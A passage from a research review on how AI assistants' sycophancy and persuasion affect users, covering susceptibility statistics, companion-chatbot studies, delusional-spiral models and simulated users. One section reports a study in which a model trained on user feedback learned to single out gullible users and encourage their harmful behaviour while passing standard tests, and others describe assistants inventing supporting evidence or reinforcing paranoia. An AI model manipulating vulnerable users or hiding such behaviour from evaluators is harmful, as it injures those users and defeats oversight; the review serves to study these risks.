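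The same data could show how much people differ in how easily they are persuaded. The three studies of political attitudes include 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, or about four each. The main analysis gives each person a separate baseline but assumes that persuasion has the same effect on everyone. Adding a random slope for each person would make it possible to estimate how much that effect varies, though four conversations are too few to measure it well for any one person.

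### Why moderators are hard to find

A moderator is a trait that changes the size of an effect. If X is 1 for a warm assistant and 0 for a plain one, and T is a trait such as anxiety, the usual equation is

Y = a + b·T + c·X + d·T·X + error

The coefficient b shows how the trait relates to the outcome among people with the plain assistant. The coefficient d shows how much more the warm assistant moves someone for each extra point of the trait, so d is the measure of susceptibility.

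A trait can predict distress well without predicting susceptibility. For example, anxious users might average 6.0 for distress with the plain assistant and 6.3 with the warm one, while calm users average 3.0 and 3.3. In a survey of people with the warm assistant, the anxious ones would report nearly twice as much distress. But the warm assistant would have added 0.3 points in both groups, so d would be zero. Similarly, people in the first experiment of *Just the Facts* who believed a conspiracy theory were more religious than the others and less likely to have a degree, but those differences don't show whose beliefs an AI can change.

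Estimating d takes far more people than estimating an average effect. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 and the average effect is 0.8, a trial with 196 people has an 80% chance of detecting it. Suppose the effect is 1.0 for the anxious half and 0.6 for the calm half. Each estimate uses only half the sample, and the difference between them contains the errors of both, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect. The difference of 0.4 is also half the average effect, so detecting it with the same probability takes 4² = 16 times as many people, or about 3,100.

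A trial needs even more people when its measure of the trait is noisy. *Just the Facts* used two questions to measure how often people had already heard arguments against their belief, with a reliability of 0.62. Testing a moderator with that reliability takes about 1/0.62 = 1.6 times as many people as testing one measured without error, which would bring the hypothetical trial to 5,000 people.

Small studies can't show that a trait makes no difference. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), an experiment on recognising bias through dialogues with AI, reports that its effects were broadly consistent across groups. But only 12 of its roughly 160 participants identified as disabled, and only about 25 had never used a chatbot.

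### Loneliness and companion chatbots

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Neuroticism was the strongest predictor of loneliness (a standardised coefficient of 0.36), followed by having a small social network. Session length did not significantly predict loneliness (0.06). Because the survey had no comparison group, it can show which users were lonely but not which ones the chatbots made lonelier.

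The team also sorted the participants into seven profiles:

| Profile | Share | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Adjusted Moderate Users | 23.0% | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled Dependent Users | 18.3% | High | Below average |
| Lonely Light Users | 14.6% | Average | High |
| Lonely Moderate Users | 13.6% | Average | High |
| AI-Wary Light Users | 11.9% | Average to low | Low |
| Socially Challenged Frequent Users | 10.9% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |
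| Disengaged Light Users | 7.7% | Minimal | Average |

Fulfilled Dependent Users and Lonely Moderate Users had the highest scores for problematic use, but only the Lonely Moderate Users were unusually lonely. Liu and colleagues conclude that similar use can lead to very different outcomes depending on the user. That may be true, but they sorted users by psychological traits as well as use, which would tend to put lonely and sociable people in separate profiles even if chatbots affected nobody. The profiles also overlap heavily. Their average silhouette score was −0.04, where 1 means perfectly separate groups, so the typical participant was about as close to another profile as to their own.

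*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* can show more about susceptibility because it had a control group. Of its 183 participants, 155 finished the 21 days, 78 using the companion chatbot Replika and 77 playing word games. On the first day, participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. Those who wanted these more later anthropomorphised the chatbot more, attributing humanlike qualities such as feelings or consciousness to it. People who anthropomorphised it more also reported a greater impact from it, usually positive, on their relationships with other people.

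The researchers suggest that anthropomorphism explains how the desire to connect leads to social effects. But they asked the word-game players the same questions about the games, and the coefficients allow a comparison:

| Link | Chatbot | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to connect → anthropomorphism | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Anthropomorphism → reported social impact | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Desire to connect → reported social impact, in total | 0.29 | 0.19 |

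The link between wanting company and anthropomorphism seems specific to the chatbot. The link between anthropomorphism and reported impact is just as strong for crosswords, which suggests that some people give high ratings to whatever they are asked to rate. The bottom row comes closest to a test of susceptibility, but its difference of 0.10 is too small to mean much in a study of this size. People who anthropomorphised the chatbot more also scored no differently on a separate scale of social health.

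Loneliness on the first day did not predict anthropomorphism (a correlation of 0.03). The researchers also divided the chatbot users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on mental health, loneliness, self-esteem and similar measures. The more vulnerable group did not report significantly greater social impact (p = 0.40), but with groups this small, the comparison would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.65 standard deviations. The associations between user traits and outcomes in the four-week ChatGPT trial need similarly cautious interpretation.

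### Trust, experience and age

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants either read an AI's response to someone else's dispute or discussed a conflict of their own with an AI. When the AI took the user's side, participants rated the user as more in the right, by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale in the reading study and 1.03 in the live conversations. The effect barely changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and they concluded that anyone can be susceptible.

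Statistical controls can't show whether some people are far more susceptible than others, because in a randomised experiment they would leave the average effect much the same either way. The tests of moderators are more relevant. Twelve had p-values below 0.05, but the published corrections imply about 260 tests, so around 13 would be expected by chance alone. The only result to survive correction came from the reading study, where sycophancy had a larger effect on judgments of who was right among people with more favourable attitudes to AI (0.31 points more for each point of attitude). Favourable attitudes also went with a larger drop in willingness to repair the relationship, by 0.21 points in the reading study and 0.20 in the live one. Neither of these two results survived correction, but they agree closely enough to make this moderator worth testing again.

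*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi et al., 2026) found no such role for trust. The researchers used two dilemmas to ask 56 younger and 74 older adults whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, then showed them ChatGPT's arguments against their answer. About a third switched sides in each dilemma. Trust in AI and experience with it did not predict who switched, but low confidence in the first answer did. Older adults changed their ratings more than younger adults in one dilemma. In the other, older adults with lower cognitive functioning were more likely to switch.

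The study was small and not preregistered, and it had no control group that answered twice without seeing a counterargument. Unsure people often change their answers when asked again, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the changes among unconfident participants.

Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample and tested 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded. Only initial attitude and knowledge of the issue significantly changed AI's advantage over human persuaders. The advantage was 7.0 percentage points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. It was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. But these results compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show who is more susceptible to AI. If an AI moves one person by 15 points and a human moves them by 9, the gap is 6 points, the same as for someone whom the AI moves by 8 and the human by 2.

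A trait that predicts whose opinion changes just after a conversation might not predict who keeps the new opinion months later. When the team contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### A vulnerable few, or everyone?

Some researchers expect serious harm mainly among a small group of vulnerable people, such as those prone to delusions. Others, including Cheng and colleagues, think ordinary users are at risk too, and the simulation in which a perfectly rational user comes to believe something false supports their view in principle. There is little direct evidence on delusion-proneness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, but six were conceptual and the other tested chatbots on written scenarios.

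*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from people who came to harm and from their relatives or friends. Only 32.4% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 5.9% a psychotic disorder, while 44.9% described what may have been the first appearance of a mental illness. Relatives and friends probably left out many earlier diagnoses, which appeared in 54.7% of first-hand reports but only 8.9% of second-hand ones, so these figures are weak evidence that most victims were not previously vulnerable. The raters also agreed poorly on what counted as a first illness (κ = 0.35).

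Even accurate figures of this kind wouldn't settle the argument, because the two sides can be right about different quantities. If 1% of chatbot users have a psychotic disorder and they account for 5.9% of the people harmed, their risk is (5.9/1) / (94.1/99) = 6.2 times that of other users. But 94% of the people harmed would have no such disorder, so protecting only the high-risk group would miss most cases.

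The higher risk doesn't measure susceptibility either, since people with psychotic disorders can have delusions without a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users (about 560,000 people) show signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate has the same limitation, because it counts people who seem unwell, whatever the cause. It also relies on automated analysis.

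To tell the two views apart, researchers need to measure people's traits before they use an assistant, assign the assistants at random, and compare the whole distribution of outcomes as well as the average. In the example that opened this section, a warm assistant moved either everyone by 0.5 points or one user in ten by five. If outcomes normally have a variance of 4, moving everyone equally leaves it unchanged. Moving one user in ten by five points raises it to 4 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 6.25, provided that those users would otherwise have scored like everyone else. A trial with a few hundred people could detect that increase. If only one user in 1,000 moved that far, the variance would be 4.02, and only a protective trial on a company's scale could detect the difference.

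### Using susceptibility to target people

Anyone who can measure users' susceptibility can also exploit it, and an assistant may learn to exploit it without being given a score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour. The background descriptions of this second group hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the therapist. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while it behaved appropriately with the rest.

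The simulated users gave fairly obvious cues, and real users may be harder to tell apart. Still, the experiment shows how training on user feedback could give the most exploitable people a worse assistant than everyone else gets. Testers could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of the exploitable 2%, and the trained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training had little effect, and screening the training conversations with another language model sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

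Data from persuasion research could help people target others with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with how far each person's views moved could be used to train persuasive AI.

Low reliability offers little protection against such targeting. In the invented turn-level trial, the score from a single conversation had a reliability of only 0.31. A company that aimed its flattery at the top-scoring tenth of users would still get an average effect of 0.69 points instead of 0.4, and it wouldn't care that it had misjudged many individuals. Using the same score to protect people would be harder, because 64% of the most susceptible tenth would go unflagged and an equal number of other users would be restricted unnecessarily.

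Liu and colleagues recommend tools that identify at-risk users and offer them usage limits or mental health resources. Such tools would require companies to hold the same information that makes it possible to target those users. A change that applies to everyone, such as less praise for untested ideas, doesn't require scoring users for risk and reaches people whom scoring would miss.

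## Simulated users and formal models of the feedback loop

Simulated users let researchers run experiments that would be unethical with people, such as having an assistant endorse a user's delusions. Researchers can also repeat a conversation as often as they like with a simulated beekeeper who has no memory of the earlier runs. They can keep the beekeeper's instructions the same while they change the assistant, or the reverse. They can also stop at turn 20, show a warm reply to 100 copies of the beekeeper and a plain one to another 100, and compare the next messages. This applies the replay method to the user's side and directly estimates the assistant's influence on that simulated user. The estimate applies to people only if the simulated user reacts to replies roughly as people do.

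### Scripted, prompted and trained users

The simplest simulated user is a script, whose messages stay the same whatever the assistant writes. If two assistants receive the same script many times and one endorses the beekeeper's theory more often, the difference must come from the assistants. Evaluators can also rewrite the script to see how the user's words affect the assistant. A script can't show how the assistant influences the user, because the assistant's replies don't change the user's next message. *KnowSim* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for evaluators, who can't measure this influence with scripts and have too few live participants to test many combinations of users and assistants.

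A reactive user is a language model that reads each reply before it writes the next message. Most researchers prompt an ordinary assistant to play the part, but an assistant's training makes it agreeable. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,000 conversations in which the assistant, unsure how to answer the simulated user's question, offered help with something else. GPT-4o, playing the user, stuck to its question only 71% of the time. In another test, the assistant asked the user to supply the answer, and GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on both tests, so a stronger model can be worse at simulating a user. This matters for measuring influence because a simulated user that gives way this easily will make almost any assistant look influential.

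Naous and colleagues' alternative, UserLM-8b, was trained to write the user's side of 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations. It stuck to its question 95% of the time and stayed in role 94%. It was also much better at ending conversations where real users had ended them, which matters for any study of who drops out. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) calls training on the user's side of conversation logs a standard approach.

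Real logs record what users wrote after each reply, but not necessarily why. If the assistant often praised people who were already growing more enthusiastic for reasons that don't appear in the text, a simulated user trained on these logs may learn to follow praise with enthusiasm even if the praise had no effect. It can then produce realistic conversations and still wrongly predict how real users would respond when a researcher changes the assistant.

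### A rational user and a flattering assistant

Some researchers replace the user with equations instead. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether flattery could mislead someone who weighs evidence by the rules of probability. Applied to the beekeeper, each round of their simulation has four steps:

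- The beekeeper states an opinion about whether the hum predicts rain. If they are 60% sure that it does, they say so 60% of the time and say the opposite otherwise.
- The assistant privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each supports the idea with probability 3/5 if the idea is true and 2/5 if it is false.
- With probability 1 − π, the assistant picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the beekeeper has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
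- The beekeeper updates their belief, assuming that the assistant is impartial.

If p is the beekeeper's current belief in the idea, the update after a supporting reply is

new p = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p))

Suppose the beekeeper starts out 50% sure that the hum predicts rain, and says that it does. Both pieces of evidence go against the idea, but the assistant is in its flattering mode and invents a match. The beekeeper's belief rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 60%. A second supporting reply would raise it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69%. Each supporting reply multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each opposing reply divides them by 1.5, so the beekeeper becomes 99% sure once there have been 12 more supporting replies than opposing ones.

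In the simulations, the idea is always false. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the idea. With an impartial assistant, this almost never happened. (By a standard formula for random walks, the chance is at most (2/3)¹², or 0.8%.) The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1 and reached 50% at π = 1. As a rough guide to realistic values of π, the paper cites a 2025 study that measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in leading systems of the time.

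The reason is that the chance of a supporting reply depends on the user's own belief:

P(reply supports the false idea) = 0.4(1 − π) + πp

When π is 0.5, this chance exceeds one half once the user is more than 60% sure. Below that level, belief tends to fall back toward the truth, and above it, belief tends to grow. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) develops a similar mathematical model with two stable states of belief, one of them delusional, and a critical threshold.

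To find out how much the feedback mattered, Chandra and colleagues also simulated an assistant that made random claims as often as the other assistant flattered users. At every level of π above zero, users fell into false certainty less often with the random assistant than with the flattering one. The random assistant also misleads users, but nothing they say affects its replies, much as in a yoked control group. The additional spirals in this simulation therefore require both the user, whose stated opinion sets the direction, and the assistant, whose rule returns that opinion as evidence.

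### Facts only, and a warning

Restricting the assistant to true statements helps less than one might expect, because it can still choose which truth to report. Even when the idea is false, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If the user states the opposite opinion, the flattering assistant reports support for the false idea only when both pieces support it, which happens 16% of the time. The tipping points under the published settings are then as follows:

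| Flattery rate π | Assistant can invent evidence | Facts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | None |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 71% |

When the assistant can't invent evidence, a user who starts at 50% is much further from the tipping point, but a chance run of supporting facts can still take them past it. Chandra and colleagues found that facts-only replies lowered the rate of false certainty, though that rate still rose with π. The increase was significant even at π = 0.1, where there is no tipping point and flattery only makes misleading runs of evidence somewhat more common once the user leans toward the idea.

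The team then simulated a warned user, who knows how the flattering assistant works but not how often it flatters, and who estimates both π and whether the idea is true. This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely. If they say that the hum predicts rain and the assistant agrees, they reason that it would have agreed with probability 0.8 if the idea were true and 0.7 if it were false, so their belief rises only from 50% to 53%. When the assistant can invent evidence, a reply that contradicts the user must have come from its impartial mode, so the user gives it full weight.

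Warned users became falsely certain much less often than unwarned ones. Their rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial assistant when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and it fell from 0.6 upward because heavy flattery is easy to notice. Combining the warning with facts-only replies also kept the rate below that of unwarned users but did not eliminate the effect. The facts-only assistant misled warned users more than the assistant that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that flattery is harder to detect when the assistant selects facts than when it invents them.

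The remaining risk is small for any one warned user. If ideas are as likely to be true as false, someone who understands the assistant's strategy and reasons correctly will be right at least 99% of the time when they are 99% sure. They can therefore become that sure of a false idea in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery they consider possible. This limit doesn't apply to unwarned users, because they update correctly from a wrong assumption about the assistant.

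Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a flattering assistant. Real people may reason worse, but they have defences that the simulated user lacks. A beekeeper can ask a neighbour, check the rainfall records, give each reply less weight than the formula does or get bored and leave. The starting belief of 50% is also high for an outlandish idea. A beekeeper who starts at 1% needs 23 more supporting replies than opposing ones to become 99% sure, and with π = 0.5 most replies will oppose the idea until the beekeeper's belief passes 60%. The simulation proves that a spiral can happen without irrationality. It can't show how often spirals happen or whether people in real ones reasoned this way.

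### Two copies of one language model

Dohnány and colleagues used language models instead of equations to test their theory of mutual belief amplification. In the theory, the loop arises because assistants flatter users and adapt to the conversation, while people favour evidence for what they already believe and attribute human qualities to the assistant. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given level of paranoia, who began by wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. A second copy played the assistant, with one of six personas ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

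Across 300 ten-turn conversations, the assistant's paranoia predicted the user's in the next message (coefficient 0.374), and the user's paranoia predicted the assistant's (0.450). The regressions controlled for each speaker's own earlier paranoia, the position in the conversation and the pairing of personas.

These figures show that paranoia can pass in both directions between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, but not that it passes from an assistant to a person, because the simulation assumes that people respond as GPT-4o-mini does when it plays a user. The researchers also instructed some of the assistants to reinforce paranoia, to imitate what might develop over a long relationship, so the study doesn't establish that an ordinary assistant would come to do so. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking and present the study as groundwork for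 controlled tests. The two coefficients may also be nearly equal because the same model played both parts. In logs of real delusional conversations, Mehta and colleagues found that users' influence faded faster than assistants'.

### Structural drift

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* uses Chandra and colleagues' result to divide drift into two kinds. Structural drift is what remains with an ideal user who has clear goals and no emotions or social needs. Real-world drift also includes the effects of users confiding in the assistant, rewarding the replies that suit them and gradually ceasing to correct it. The assistant's guesses about what the user really wants stay in the conversation history and shape its later guesses. In the paper's example, a tired user repeatedly refuses to write an overdue report. The assistant keeps proposing easier ways to write it, and finally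 takes the user's continued chatting as a sign of willingness.

The paper defines alignment drift as a change in the assistant, whose replies come to depend less on the user's latest message. If researchers could measure structural drift, they could subtract it from the total and attribute the rest to what users bring. Chandra and colleagues' simulation can't provide a minimum for drift in the assistant, because its assistant follows the same rule in every round and only the user's belief changes.

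The paper doesn't supply one for the user either, although it calls structural drift a theoretical lower bound. It would be a lower bound only if human traits could add to drift but never reduce it, and boredom and stubbornness can reduce it. The paper also argues that drift can slow but not reverse while a conversation continues. Lu and colleagues' results count against this, at least for the property they measured, because a few ordinary how-to questions returned Qwen to its normal range. The framework has no data of its own, so its value is in suggesting what to measure, such as whether corrections lose their effect as a conversation gets longer.

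### Simulated users built from Reddit posts

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on real people's writing. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling unreal. For comparison, they matched these with users of forums on subjects such as engineering and cooking. GPT-5-nano received five of each person's posts and instructions to imitate that person's style, then talked to GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns.

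The outcome measure was DelusionScore, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a message is delusion-related. The classifier learned to distinguish posts in the first set of forums from posts in the second, so a high score means a message reads like a post from a forum about such experiences. A calm description of a past episode could also score high.

With GPT-5, the score rose by 0.021 per turn for simulated users from the first group and fell by 0.013 per turn for those from the second. The other two assistants gave similar results. A steady rise of 0.021 per turn over 34 turns, centered on the reported average of 0.75, would end at about 1.10, above the maximum score of 1. The rise must therefore level off or cover fewer turns.

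Shimgekar and colleagues also report that the first group's scores increased progressively, by an average of 233% over the comparison group. Their published averages don't support that figure. With GPT-5, the first group averaged 0.75 and the comparison group 0.37, a difference of 103%. The first group's average was also about twice as high with the other two assistants. A percentage wouldn't make sense for the slopes either, since one is positive and the other negative.

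The larger problem is that the two groups have different users but the same assistants. A difference between the groups shows that the posts given to GPT-5-nano affect how the conversation develops. To show that the assistant amplified anything, the study would need the same simulated users to write to a notebook, or to an assistant that only acknowledged their messages. The team validated the simulated users only on style. Their word choice correlated more strongly with the real person's posts (0.75 to 0.80) than with a random user's (0.61 to 0.70), but this doesn't show whether they react to a reply as that person would.

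The study's third experiment gives better evidence of whether the upward trend comes from the users or the assistant, because it keeps the users the same and changes the assistant. Before each reply, the researchers gave the assistant the DelusionScore of the user's latest message. The trend then reversed, to −0.019 per turn with GPT-5, and the assistant became more cautious and steered toward neutral clarification. So the replies influenced the simulated users' language. But a change of subject would also lower the score, even if the user remained just as convinced. Giving another group of assistants a randomly chosen score would help show whether the reversal depends on accurate information about the user or only on a reminder to be careful.

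### The Princeton audit

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit led by researchers at Princeton, paired the same simulated user with different versions of an assistant. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, played a "seeker" in 56 conversations of 20 turns. The team wrote 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, and used each one with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's programming interface. Research assistants copied every message by hand for the ChatGPT conversations.

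GPT-4o's harmful behaviours, such as escalation and sycophancy, were nearly twice as intense through the programming interface as in the product, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved slightly worse in the product. Most automated tests use the programming interface, so they may find behaviour that the product's users rarely see, or miss behaviour that they do see.

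The date of a test can matter as much as the access route. In an earlier benchmark from August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour through the API. When the team repeated the same prompts through the API in October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the system's name had not changed. A researcher who compared simulated users in August with real users in October could easily mistake this change for a difference between simulated and real users.

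The audit's example of how similar averages can hide different patterns over a conversation is referrals to outside help. In the product, GPT-4o and GPT-5 made these referrals at similar rates overall, but GPT-4o's rate peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's rose until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is clearly better for a user who is getting worse.

Because the simulated user, Kimi K2, reacted to each reply, the conversations could diverge after the first exchange. The differences between versions therefore reflect both each assistant's own tendencies and its responses to a user its earlier replies had influenced. Replaying one fixed set of user messages through all four versions would separate these two effects. Each version had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual turns). The team had not calibrated Kimi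 K2 against real conversations. In one chat, the simulated user kept sending messages while it reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital.

### When the simulated user drifts

A simulated user may change over a conversation for reasons unrelated to the assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* measured this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who told a friend about their school day, and a neutral language model played the friend. Judges who couldn't see the persona's instructions rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

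Without any correction, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. If the friend had been an assistant for students with ADHD, a researcher might have credited it with removing nearly three quarters of the symptoms. Some of the fall may have happened because the conversation moved to subjects that gave the student less reason to mention difficulties, but that would not be evidence of treatment either.

Repeating the full persona slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method used a separate language model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, then write specific instructions for the next message. This slowed the decline by 87%, though the average still fell to 18.9. Timing interventions by monitoring the drift worked no better overall than following a fixed schedule.

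Such corrections can erase the influence a study is trying to measure. If an instruction tells the simulated beekeeper to return to their original level of conviction, it also cancels any change that the assistant produced. Researchers can safely restore traits that the assistant isn't supposed to affect, such as short messages or an impatient manner, but the belief under study has to be free to change.

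### Checking a simulated user

Researchers can measure the simulator's own drift by first having it talk to a neutral partner. Suppose a simulated beekeeper's conviction falls from 6 to 4 with a partner that only asks bland questions, and from 6 to 5 with the assistant (the numbers are invented). If the simulator's own drift was the same in both conversations, the assistant raised conviction by one point relative to the neutral partner, even though it seems to have calmed the beekeeper by one point.

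The next check is whether the simulated user responds to the assistant as people do. Researchers can stop real conversations just after an assistant's reply, have the simulator write the next message many times, and compare the results with what the real users wrote. If each extra point of praise from the assistant goes with a rise of 0.1 in real users' enthusiasm and 0.4 in the simulator's, the simulator is probably too easily influenced by the assistant. This comparison is useful even if neither figure is a causal effect, because both come from the same conversation histories. A turn-level trial would provide better data because it randomly assigns the replies that real users see.

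In the largest comparison of this kind, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators completed the same 165 customer service tasks with the same AI agent. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. As a simulator, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and simulators generally complained less. The agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers but 63.6% with people.

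UserLM-8b had realistic training data but still scored just 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Rewriting a simulator's prompt based on the findings made some behaviours more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. These tasks involved flights and refunds, so the gap may be larger or smaller in conversations about beliefs. The simulators' excessive cooperation would be a particular concern there, because a user who seldom objects gives an assistant little reason to reconsider.

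*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. The two views are compatible if the goal is to rank assistants. A simulator that is too easy to persuade, to the same degree with every assistant, could still rank them correctly, though it would exaggerate how much each one changes a person's views.

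Repeating a study with a second simulator shows whether the result depends on the particular simulator used. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants with different simulators, then tests each assistant with other simulators and with real people. For studies of influence, the second simulator should be a different kind of system. Two assistants prompted to play users may produce the same result simply because both learned to be accommodating, so pairing one with a simulator trained on real user logs is a harder test. Zhou and colleagues advise having people complete a subset of the tasks, both easy and hard, and reporting whether the main conclusions still hold.
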